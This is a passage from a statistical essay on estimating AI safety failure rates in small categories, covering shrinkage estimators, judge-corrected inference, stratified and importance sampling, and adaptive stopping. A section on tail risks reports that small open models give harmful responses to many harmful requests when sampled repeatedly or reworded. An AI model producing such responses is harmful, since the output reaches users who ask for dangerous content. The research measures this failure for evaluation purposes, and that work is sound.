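Here θᵢ is the true failure rate, xᵢ is a set of known facts about the category, and β is a set of coefficients shared by all categories. The category effect vᵢ is the amount by which a category departs from its prediction. The model assumes that eᵢ and vᵢ both follow normal distributions. Its estimate is

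gᵢzᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)xᵢβ, with gᵢ = s²/(s² + dᵢ).

In this version, s² measures only the differences between categories that xᵢ does not predict. Better predictors therefore make s² smaller, put more weight on the prediction and reduce the error. Without predictors, every category's estimate moves towards the same average, as it does with pooling alone.

The analyst has to estimate s² from the data. Direct estimates differ partly because the true rates differ and partly because of sampling noise, so the usual approach is to subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the direct estimates. If the direct estimates have a variance of 0.0025 and their sampling variances average 0.0016, the estimate of s² is 0.0009, the value in the example above. If the result is negative, the analyst sets s² to zero, and every estimate then equals its prediction.

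This works better with many categories. With a dozen, the figure of 0.0025 has a standard error of about 0.0011, so the data would hardly distinguish an s² of zero from one of 0.0018. Safety reports often have only about a dozen categories, so the choice between almost complete and moderate pooling would often depend heavily on chance or on a prior.

### The first uses in AI evaluation

Two papers brought these ideas to AI evaluation in 2024. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested an empirical Bayes estimator, in which the analyst estimates the prior distribution from the data, as with s² above, instead of choosing it in advance. Their estimator has the same weight as the Fay–Herriot model but takes its predictions from a flexible machine-learning regression. To avoid fitting the regression to the noise it was supposed to remove,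 they split the data in half and used each half to make predictions for the other.

In one study, researchers tested four small language models on question-answering datasets with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. They drew a sample from each dataset 1,000 times and compared the accuracy estimated for each subgroup with the model's accuracy on the full data. On the multiple-choice datasets, the mean squared error of empirical Bayes, which combines direct estimates with a regression, was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of regression alone. Empirical Bayes mostly followed the regression in subgroups with up to 15 questions and the direct estimate in larger ones. Its intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, but their coverage was sometimes nearer 90% than the intended 95%.

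Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of predictors from the regression in turn. Accuracy fell most when they removed the models' identities and their confidence scores, while removing the text descriptions of the topics made little difference. Most of the borrowed information was therefore about how good each model was overall, rather than about the topics. Empirical Bayes did slightly worse than the direct estimates on text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, where the direct estimates were already precise.

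In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) started from fairness testing, where combining characteristics produces small groups. A sample of 5,000 diabetes patients included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

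Their regression has a coefficient for each race, age band and gender, and another for each exact combination. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ (prediction − direct estimate)²/variance + λ Σ |coefficient|.

When λ is zero, the combination coefficients can match every direct estimate exactly. When λ is very large, all the coefficients shrink to zero and every group gets the same average. At values in between, a group's estimate can differ from what its race, age and gender would predict only if the data support the difference. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. A safety team could apply the same method to categories, languages and conversation lengths, so that its estimate for extremism in Turkish would draw on results for extremism in other languages and for other categories in Turkish.

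The method was tested on six measures of a hospital readmission model, with values from almost 74,000 admissions treated as the truth. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage method were all much more accurate than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Structured regression also gave intervals that were up to 20% narrower, with coverage close to the stated level. Getting that coverage required a special procedure, because the ordinary interval for a shrunken estimate ignores the estimate's bias and is too narrow.

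A small group's own sample gives a poor estimate of its sampling variance d. If a category has no failures in five cases, the usual formula makes d zero and g equal to 1, so the estimate stays at 0% and the category borrows nothing from the others, though it has the greatest need to. Herlihy and colleagues avoided this by estimating one variance per case from all groups together and dividing it by each group's size. This is a rough approximation for failure rates, because the variance per case is about eight times as large at a rate of 20% as at 2%.

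### Correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

Information about a category can also come from an automated judge. A judge can label every response cheaply, but its errors bias the result, while trusted human labels are accurate but few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined the two. Their method takes the judge's average over all N responses and adds the average error that the n human labels reveal:

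estimate = (judge's average over N) + (average of human label − judge's label over n).

Suppose a judge flags 7% of 10,000 responses in a category. People then label a random 200 of them and find 10 failures (5%), while the judge flagged 12 of the same 200 (6%). The judge overstated the failure rate by one percentage point in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the category is 7% − 1% = 6%. This is higher than the direct estimate of 5% because the judge flagged a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the full set.

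The precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the correction. If the judge flagged four safe responses and eight of the ten true failures, the standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the 200 human labels alone. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to one survey statisticians have used since the 1970s, with the judge's labels in place of census records.

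An inaccurate judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a tuning factor λ (unrelated to the λ in structured regression) that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = (human average over n) + λ × (judge's average over N − judge's average over n).

When λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and when λ is 1, the result is the original method. The best λ is the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. If N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate with this λ is 1 − ρ² times that of the direct estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. In the example, λ is 0.66 and the estimate is 5.7%. Its standard error is about 1.1 points, roughly what 400 human labels would give.

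The same judge helps less when failures are rare. If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, tuning with it would cut the variance by 67% at a failure rate of 20%. At a failure rate of 1%, the cut would be only 22%, because most of the flagged responses would be false alarms. A small sample can also give a false impression of certainty. If people and the judge agree on all 30 labelled responses, the estimated error of the correction is zero, just as the usual interval for a direct estimate has zero width when the sample contains no failures.

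The method remains valid with an inaccurate judge only if the judge is independent of the labelled data, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). A team that adjusts the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts match the team's 200 labels cannot use those labels to measure the judge's remaining error. The labels must also come from a random sample, or at least one with known selection probabilities, because a correction learned from user complaints would apply only to responses like the ones users complained about.

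Each category needs its own correction, because a judge may be accurate on drugs but miss coded extremist language. Mozer analyses the same problem in comparisons between treated and control groups. If the analyst uses one pooled correction for both groups, the correction cancels out of the comparison, and the result is biased by the difference in the judge's average error between them. More labels do not reduce that bias. When two models are compared this way, a judge that is more lenient towards the new model's style would create an apparent improvement.

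Evaluators can borrow information from other categories and still correct each category's estimate with its own labels. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, used labels from other tasks to learn how to convert judge scores into human scores, then corrected the converted scores with the target task's own labels. In a study of whether chatbots changed the substance of their election answers based on information about the user, the method gave much narrower intervals when labels were scarce.

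They also proved that with large samples, the translation adds nothing to the tuned method unless the relationship between judge and human scores is curved. A judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has only two possible scores, and a straight line passes through any two points, so safety teams need a judge that gives graded scores to get this benefit.

### Smoothing the corrected estimates

Even a corrected estimate is noisy when a category has few human labels, so shrinkage can also benefit it. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) corrects the predictions within each problem, then shrinks the results towards those same predictions, using all the problems together to choose the amount of shrinkage. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, September 2026) develops a version for AI evaluation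 that applies the Fay–Herriot model to each category's tuned estimate instead of its direct one.

The judge, or another source of auxiliary information, can then help in two ways. Its labels for individual responses reduce the sampling variance d, and its average for each category serves as a predictor xᵢ, which can reduce s². Kawano and colleagues also tested an extension for categories that belong to larger families. It splits the category effect into a family effect and an effect specific to the category, so that each category borrows most from others in its family.

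Their benchmark study estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on each of 34 types of question, using 9,324 questions from five benchmarks. They already had phi-4's result on every question, so they could compare any estimate with the true accuracy. They drew 10% of the questions at random within each type, which gave 932 labels, an average of about 27 per type, and repeated this 100 times.

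They tried three sources of auxiliary information: the answers of an earlier model specialised in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and historical difficulty. Historical difficulty is the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered a question correctly. The table gives the root mean squared error, so 0.082 means a typical error of 8.2 percentage points.

| Estimate | Mathematics model | General model | Historical difficulty |
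|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Pooling alone | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Smoothing with families | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

The best smoother reduced the error from 0.082 to 0.059. Direct estimates needed twice as many labels to reach 0.056. Coverage of the 95% intervals was between 93% and 95% for every method in the table, so the smoothers' narrower intervals were not overconfident. In the second row, the two weak sources made the untuned method considerably worse than using no auxiliary information, which shows why tuning matters.

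Pooling alone lowered the error only slightly, from 0.0819 to 0.0804. Replacing the direct estimates with tuned ones based on historical difficulty lowered it to 0.0722, adding each type's average difficulty as a predictor lowered it to 0.0606, and grouping the types into families lowered it to 0.0594. The auxiliary information on difficulty accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total improvement.

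One possible reason is that a model may do very well on one type of question and badly on another, which makes s² large compared with d in the formula for g. If accuracies had a standard deviation of 25 points between types, g would be about 0.9 even with 27 labels, and pooling would hardly change the estimates. Failure rates on safety tests may differ by only a few points, in which case pooling alone would help much more, as in the example where it cut the squared error by 64%. The benchmark result therefore undermines the assumption that pooling helps whenever samples are small, but pooling may still be useful for safety data.

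Good auxiliary information was also hard to recognise in advance. The mathematics model and the general model predicted phi-4's individual answers about equally well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, but the general model's averages were much more useful as predictors. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages misrepresented how phi-4's accuracy varied between types. A safety judge that is strict about drugs and lenient about extremism would have the same problem, and its overall accuracy would not reveal it.

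### Conversations rated by users

In their second study, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They treated its 68,371 ratings as the traffic of a single service and estimated the mean rating in 63 categories, one for each combination of model and conversation type. A 10% sample gave 6,837 ratings, about 108 per category.

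The judge was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which predicted each user's rating from the conversation. Scoring everything cost about six dollars. The model's predictions tracked category averages much more closely than individual ratings, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.40 respectively. Some estimates also used facts about each response, including its length and whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives.

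On the 100-point scale, the direct estimates had a typical error of 2.51 points. Tuning with the judge reduced this only to 2.42, while smoothing with the judge and the facts about each response reduced it to 1.53. In the quarter of categories with the least precise direct estimates, the 95% intervals in one sample shrank from an average of 15 points to 7. Much of the improvement probably came from knowing which response the user preferred, since preferred responses averaged 82 and the rest 54. Few safety datasets will contain a signal so closely tied to the outcome.

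### Choosing an estimator from one sample

In the conversation study, grouping the categories into families improved the estimates when the judge was the only auxiliary information, but made them worse when the facts about each response were also available. No smoother was best in every setting. A real evaluator doesn't know the true values, so they need a way to choose a smoother using only the labelled sample.

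Cross-validation is the natural way to measure an estimator's error. The analyst divides each category's labels into, say, five parts, fits a candidate estimator to four of them, and compares its result with the direct estimate from the fifth. After repeating this for each part, the analyst averages the squared differences. But the direct estimate from a fifth of the data is very noisy, so even a perfect estimator would appear to have a large error.

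Dong and Li developed a method to remove the part of the bias that comes from splitting the sample, and applied it to the share of women who can read in Zambia's provinces and districts. They also showed that the popular alternative of leaving out a whole area can rank estimators in the wrong order, because it tests how well a model predicts an area with no data rather than how well it improves an estimate for an area that has some.

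A bias remains after their correction, because all five parts come from the same sample. If that sample happens to contain too few failures, each part will tend to contain too few, and an estimator that follows the direct estimate will look better than it is. Dong and Li could only put a limit on this bias, and Kawano and colleagues replaced the limit with an estimate:

final score = adjusted score − d + 2 × Cov(direct estimate, candidate).

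Here d is the variance of the direct estimate, and the covariance measures how closely a candidate follows that estimate. The formula adds d to the direct estimate's own score, because its covariance with itself is d, and subtracts d from the score of a candidate that uses no labels, because its covariance is zero.

The table gives the result for one sample from the conversation study, with scores converted to the same scale as the errors. The analyst would see only the scores.

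| Estimate | Score from one sample | Actual error over 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| Tuned, with judge | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| Tuned, with judge and response facts | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Smoothed, with judge | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| Smoothed, with judge and response facts | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Smoothed with families, with judge | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Smoothed with families, with judge and response facts | 1.72 | 1.72 |

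The new scores ranked all seven estimators correctly. Over 100 samples, the estimators with the best scores had an average error of 1.54, compared with 1.53 for those chosen by ordinary cross-validation. The new score was better at estimating the size of the error. On average it overstated the chosen estimator's error by 7%, whereas ordinary cross-validation put it at four times its true size. Dong and Li's limit was too conservative to distinguish between any two estimators.

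Single samples can still mislead. The estimator with the winning score, 1.09, had an error of 1.53. The score is also an average over all categories, weighted in this study by their share of traffic. An estimator could therefore have the best score but give a poor estimate for one small category, which could be the one that matters most for safety.

### Applying these methods to rare failures

None of this evidence comes from rare safety failures. Fogliato and colleagues measured how well models answered questions, Herlihy and colleagues studied hospital and speech recognition systems, and Kawano and colleagues measured accuracy and user satisfaction. Estimation is easier in these settings than for an event that happens 1% of the time, because accuracy on a hard benchmark is often well away from 0% and 100%, and a rating out of 100 carries more information than a yes-or-no label.

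Kawano and colleagues point out that the model's assumptions matter most in the smallest categories, which borrow the most information. The normal approximation for the sampling error is least accurate there, and a poor prediction distorts the estimate most. According to *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026), statisticians have used the Fay–Herriot model successfully with many yes-or-no outcomes. But an outcome such as literacy is usually common enough for a small sample to contain both answers.

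In the benchmark study, Kawano and colleagues left a question type out of the results if its sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because its estimated variance was then zero. This rule removed an average of 0.6 of the 34 types per sample. If each type had been a request category with a 2% failure rate and 27 labels, about 20 of the 34 (58%) would have had no failures, and the rule would have removed them. Five-fold cross-validation would be even harder, because each fold would have about five labels, and nine out of ten folds would contain no failures.

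A Beta-binomial model avoids the normal approximation by modeling the counts directly, and it can borrow information if we estimate its prior from the other categories. Suppose that prior is Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. After five safe responses in a new category, the estimated failure rate is 1/105, or just under 1%, and the 95% credible interval extends to 3.5%. With a flat prior, the estimate would be 14% and the interval would extend to 46%. Nearly all of the gain in precision comes from the other categories, since the five responses have a weight of only 5/105. Two failures in the five would raise the estimate to just 2.9%.

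Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested a more flexible version that learns the shared distribution from the counts. They used five attempts at each task to predict how consistently a model would succeed over 60. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 points to 1.4. On a collection of only 30 mathematics tasks, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8, and direct estimates were better once there were enough attempts to observe the outcome. These errors are for whole benchmarks, so the study supports modelling counts directly but does not test the estimate for any single category. The larger gain also came with thousands of tasks from which to learn the shared distribution, while a safety report with a dozen categories has only a dozen failure rates to learn it from.

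## The case for collecting data differently

Shrinkage and automated judges help an evaluator get more out of the available cases, but they can't replace missing ones. If a sample contains no conversations about extremism, any figure for extremism rests entirely on assumptions about how it resembles other categories. The alternative is to first decide which categories need a figure, and then collect enough cases in each.

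This approach relies on probability samples, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Because the evaluator knows these chances, they can be unequal, and a sample can contain a much larger share of a rare category than the traffic does and still give a correct overall failure rate.

### Oversampling and weighting

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups and chooses how many cases to draw at random from each. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations in a month and a classifier flags 10,000 of them (0.1%) as being about self-harm. A simple random sample of 2,000 would include about two flagged conversations, and getting 500 would take about 500,000 labels. The evaluator can instead draw 500 from the flagged conversations and 1,500 from the rest.

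| | Flagged as self-harm | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the traffic | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Conversations in the sample | 500 | 1,500 |
| Weight of each | 20 | 6,660 |
| Failures in the sample | 40 | 3 |
| Estimated failures in the traffic | 800 | 19,980 |

The weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection, so it is the number of real conversations that each sampled one represents. Adding up the weights of the failures gives the overall rate:

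(40 × 20 + 3 × 6,660) / 10,000,000 = 0.21%.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Without the weights, the rate would be 43 failures in 2,000, or 2.15%, which is ten times too high because flagged conversations make up a quarter of the sample.

Every flagged conversation has the same weight, so the failure rate among them is 40 in 500, or 8%, with a Wilson interval from 5.9% to 10.7%. The standard error of the overall rate is about 13% larger than it would be with a simple random sample of 2,000. That small loss of precision is worth accepting to get 500 self-harm cases instead of two.

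*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for AI agents, used this design. Only 11.5% of the add-ons came with scripts, but they made up 40% of the sample so that it would include enough cases of rare vulnerabilities. Each add-on with scripts therefore had a weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and each one without scripts had a weight of 1.48.

Stratifying can also reduce the number of labels needed to check a classifier. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation that grouped cases into ten strata by predicted probability, drew 60 from each and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the variance of the estimated recall (the share of true cases that the classifier catches) was almost three times smaller than with random sampling. When an LLM judge does most of the labelling, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026)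 recommends setting a different rate of human review for each stratum. This saves the most reviews when the judge is reliable in some strata and poor in others, and the reliable strata contain most of the cases.

### The cost of unequal weights

Oversampling depends on finding the rare cases before anyone has labelled them, and classifiers miss some. Suppose one of the 1,500 unflagged conversations turns out to be about self-harm. It has a weight of 6,660, while the 500 flagged ones have a combined weight of 10,000. The estimated failure rate for self-harm would fall from 8% to 4.8% if the model's response was safe, or rise to 45% if it was a failure.

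The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision, warns of this problem. A common approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For these 501 conversations, it is about 6. Leaving out the missed conversation would give a much narrower interval, but the interval would be for the failure rate among only the conversations that the classifier recognises.

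A large system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest shows how to manage the trade-off. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each day, the system samples items with probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant),

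where the risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The constant ensures that even an item with a score of zero could enter the sample. Without it, no weight could make the sample represent such items.

Using the risk score, rather than sampling by views alone, raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect week-to-week relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so those reports would have been a poor substitute for sampling.

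A bad risk score makes these estimates less precise but does not bias them, which is an advantage over shrinkage. In a simulation, degrading the score widened the intervals by up to 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

Favouring risky items too strongly makes estimates less precise. In simulations, making the sampling probability proportional to the risk score narrowed the intervals by about 46%. Using the square of the score narrowed them by roughly another 15%, but using the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few violating items with low scores and very large weights could then dominate the estimate.

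### When nobody knows the chances of selection

Developers often have plenty of labelled conversations that are not a probability sample. Kawano and colleagues point out that a conversation often reaches a human grader because someone complained, an automatic system flagged it or a reviewer noticed it. Nobody knows how likely each conversation was to be selected, so its sampling weight can't be calculated.

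Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, the collection of rated conversations from their smoothing study, to show how much this can bias results. PRISM participants saw several responses and chose one to continue with. On average, they rated the chosen responses 81.7 out of 100 and the others 54.1. The researchers repeatedly drew samples in which a rejected response was almost twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, then analysed them as if they were random samples. The resulting bias was similar to that of a typical opt-in online survey.

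With 5% of the ratings sampled, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was in the sample had a magnitude of only 0.029. Yet the 95% intervals for the 63 categories contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, and a larger sample did not remove the bias.

A formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 explains why such a small correlation matters. If a sample contains a fraction f of the population, the error of its average is

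correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of the outcome.

With f at 5%, the square root is 4.4, so the error is about an eighth of a standard deviation. The biased sample had about 3,400 ratings, but an error of that size is typical of a random sample of 63.

In a single category, 5% of the ratings is about 54. With a bias of an eighth of a standard deviation, a 95% interval from 54 ratings would contain the true value about 85% of the time. With four times as many ratings and the same bias, the interval would contain the true value only about 54% of the time, because it would be half as wide but still centred on the wrong value.

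A judge would not have solved the problem. Kawano and colleagues' judge scored chosen responses only about five points higher than rejected ones, while users rated them about 28 points higher. Correcting the judge with the biased sample would leave most of the bias in the result. Weighting would have worked here, because the researchers had set the selection probabilities themselves. An analyst working from user complaints would have to guess those probabilities, and couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the guess was right.

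Benchmarks are easier because the evaluator chooses the questions. Some evaluators pick a small subset that predicted earlier models' full scores well. Kawano and colleagues cite research finding that none of these selection methods consistently beats a random subset once the new model is more accurate than the earlier ones.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also decide during a test where more data would help. Adaptive stopping ends the test early for prompts or categories whose results are already precise, which leaves more of the budget for the uncertain ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool for this from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tool regularly recalculates a 97% credible interval for each prompt and each group of prompts, and by default stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. If each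 request category is its own group, sampling can continue for a rare category after the common ones have finished.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions. With a target width of five percentage points, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. The scores differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

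None of the nine settings involved very rare events, where early stopping is riskier. In a separate simulation, the event occurred in 0.65% of trials. Without a safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. The safeguard multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With the safeguard, the tool continued for 910 trials and estimated the rate at 0.8%.

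Safety teams using this safeguard would need to count failures rather than safe responses, and may need to raise its default threshold. Pilditch designed it to detect rare successes on hard tasks, so it applies only when the score is close to zero. If a test counts safe responses as successes, a model that rarely fails will score close to 100% and the safeguard will not apply. Even if the test counts failures, an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger the safeguard, because the default threshold is 1%, whereas the simulation used 10%.

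The target width should also suit the decision. An interval from 0% to 5% would meet the five-point target but would be consistent with both a model that fails once in 1,000 responses and one that fails once in 25. A narrow interval can also miss the true value more often than its stated level implies. In another of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

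### Rare requests and rare failures

Oversampling makes up for a shortage of requests in a category, but collecting more requests does not show how often a model fails on any one of them. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a safe response 999 times and a harmful one the next time. If a test uses one response per request, a 1% failure rate could mean that the model fails 1% of the time on every request or that it always fails on 1% of requests. In the second case, a developer could fix the problem by finding those requests.

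*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured failures on individual requests. Five open models each generated 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. The table compares these responses with a single response generated by always picking the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
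|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests with a harmful response rose by a factor of 6 to 60. The models' ranking also changed: Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after 1,000 responses to each request.

These figures are not failure rates. A request that draws a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being counted in the last column, so the column does little to separate it from a request that fails half the time. The column is most relevant to someone who can keep asking until the model complies, or to a service so large that many people will send similar requests.

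### Estimating very low failure rates

Generating 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, and 10,000 is still too few to measure the rarest failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculated that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million ordinary samples.

Both research groups reduced the number of samples they needed by using importance sampling, a form of oversampling for rare failures. The evaluator samples from an altered process in which failures are more common, then weights each result by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate, provided that the altered process can produce every failure that the original can.

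Angell and colleagues drew responses from a less safe version of each model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator could not apply it to a closed model without the developer's help. They tested only small models and single-message requests.

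Kim and colleagues instead changed how the questions were chosen. They used templates for mathematical word problems, each with about 100,000 versions, and learned which names and numbers tended to cause errors. In one template, about 82% of a model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Testing such values more often reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156. Most savings were far smaller. In one typical configuration, the factor was below seven for 12 of 17 combinations of model and template, even when each answer was a majority vote over many attempts, which favours the method.

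The majority vote is also a reason to doubt that the savings would carry over to safety. It removes occasional mistakes and leaves the ones a model makes consistently. For the model and template with the 156-fold saving, reducing the vote from 16 attempts to four almost eliminated the saving. A user who asks for something dangerous receives one response, not the majority answer from 16 attempts. Real requests also don't come as templates with a fixed list of values, and the search can't learn until it has found some failures.

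Even an exact failure probability for one request is little help in estimating the failure rate for a category. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to get around the safety training. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's probability of responding harmfully to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

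The researchers then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But the test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the 70% had other versions in the 30%. A new kind of request would be harder to predict.

### Test prompts that differ from real requests

The main objection to collecting data differently is that evaluators often write the extra cases themselves. Weights can correct for oversampling real traffic because each conversation had a known chance of selection. A prompt that a tester invented had no such chance, so no weighting can make a set of these prompts represent real requests. The same is true of prompts chosen for their difficulty, such as those in OpenAI's mental health tests, unless the evaluator recorded how likely each one was to be chosen.

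Invented prompts are still useful for finding failures and comparing two models on the same material. They may be the only option for an attack that no user has tried yet. But a developer who wants the failure rate in real use has to sample real conversations, which outside researchers usually can't access. Before a release, even the developer can only replay old requests to the new model. This works less well in long conversations, because the user's later messages were replies to a different model.

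### Why categories cannot be ranked by score

Even good samples do not make scores comparable across categories. Suppose a model fails on 2% of clear requests and 20% of ambiguous ones, whatever the subject. If 10% of requests about drugs and 50% of those about extremism are ambiguous, the model will fail on 3.8% of drug requests and 11% of extremism requests. The rate for extremism is higher only because more of those requests are ambiguous.

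In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point for models that predict outcomes for different groups of people. Even the best possible predictor, with unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently across groups with different make-ups, so a gap between two scores alone does not show that the model treats one group worse. If the sample is biased as well, the comparison may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

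They suggest a second comparison, in which the analyst weights the whole population to have the same mix of some characteristic as the group in question, then checks whether the gap remains. In the example above, giving ambiguous drug requests a weight of 5 and clear ones a weight of 0.56 would raise the failure rate for drugs to 11%, so the mix of requests explains the entire gap. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 100 drug requests would have an effective sample size of only 36.

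When Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census data, people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predictions of income than in predictions of public health insurance. The results depend on which characteristics the analyst chooses, and a gap they explain can still be a problem. The model may fail on ambiguous requests because its training neglected them, and the weighted comparison would not reveal this. People who ask about extremism would still face an 11% failure rate, which is the figure that matters for estimating harm.

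The method also requires the groups to overlap. If every extremism request were ambiguous and every drug request were clear, no weighting of the drug requests could make them as ambiguous as the extremism requests.

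## The case for comparing only where treated and control data overlap

If a safeguard intercepts every request about extremism, the logs contain no control cases for that category. Any estimate of the safeguard's effect on extremism would then depend on an assumption, such as that the unprotected model would have failed as often on extremism as it did on illicit drugs. The cautious course is to report the effect only for categories that have both treated and control data, and to give no figure for extremism. Even a very wide interval would mislead, because readers would infer that the data contain some information about the effect and that more of the same data would narrow the interval.

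### What a comparison requires

Statisticians define an effect through potential outcomes. Each request has two of them: Y¹ is the outcome if the request receives the change under study, and Y⁰ is the outcome if it does not. If a failure counts as 1 and a safe response as 0, the average effect is

E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰],

the amount by which the failure rate would change if every request went from control to treated. Logs reveal only one of the two outcomes for each request, so an analyst has to infer the other from similar requests.

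Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out three assumptions that make this possible. Consistency means that the outcome we see for a treated request is its Y¹, which would not hold if "the new model" was really several versions. No unmeasured confounding, also called exchangeability, means that among requests with the same recorded features, the treated and control ones would have failed equally often under the same treatment. Positivity means that either treatment was possible for every combination of features x that occurs:

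0 < P(A = 1 | X = x) < 1,

where A is 1 for treated cases and 0 for control cases. Together the assumptions give

E[Yᵃ] = Σ P(X = x) × E[Y | A = a, X = x].

For each set of features x, the analyst takes the failure rate among requests that received treatment a, weights it by how common requests with those features are, and adds up the results. If no request with features x could receive treatment a, the analyst has no failure rate to use for that set.

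Positivity is the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can check directly against the data, as *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* points out, but they often don't. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 medical studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking for violations.

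### Structural gaps and chance gaps

Zivich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sample of 246 cases in four groups. In the table, request categories stand in for the groups, a safeguard for the treatment, and policy failures for the outcome.

| Category | Failures with the safeguard | Failures without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 17 (41%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | +5 points |
| B | 9 of 38 (24%) | 11 of 26 (42%) | −19 points |
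| C | 15 of 75 (20%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | −24 points |
| D | 7 of 15 (47%) | no cases | unknown |

Category D may have no control cases because none were possible. This is a structural violation of positivity, and it often results from a rule. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of stroke patients who reach hospital after more than 24 hours. Guidelines rule out clot-dissolving treatment for these patients, so researchers cannot use a patient registry to estimate its effect on them. Similarly, if a model always refuses a certain kind of request, researchers cannot use its logs to estimate what would have happened if it had answered, even if they collect more months of data.

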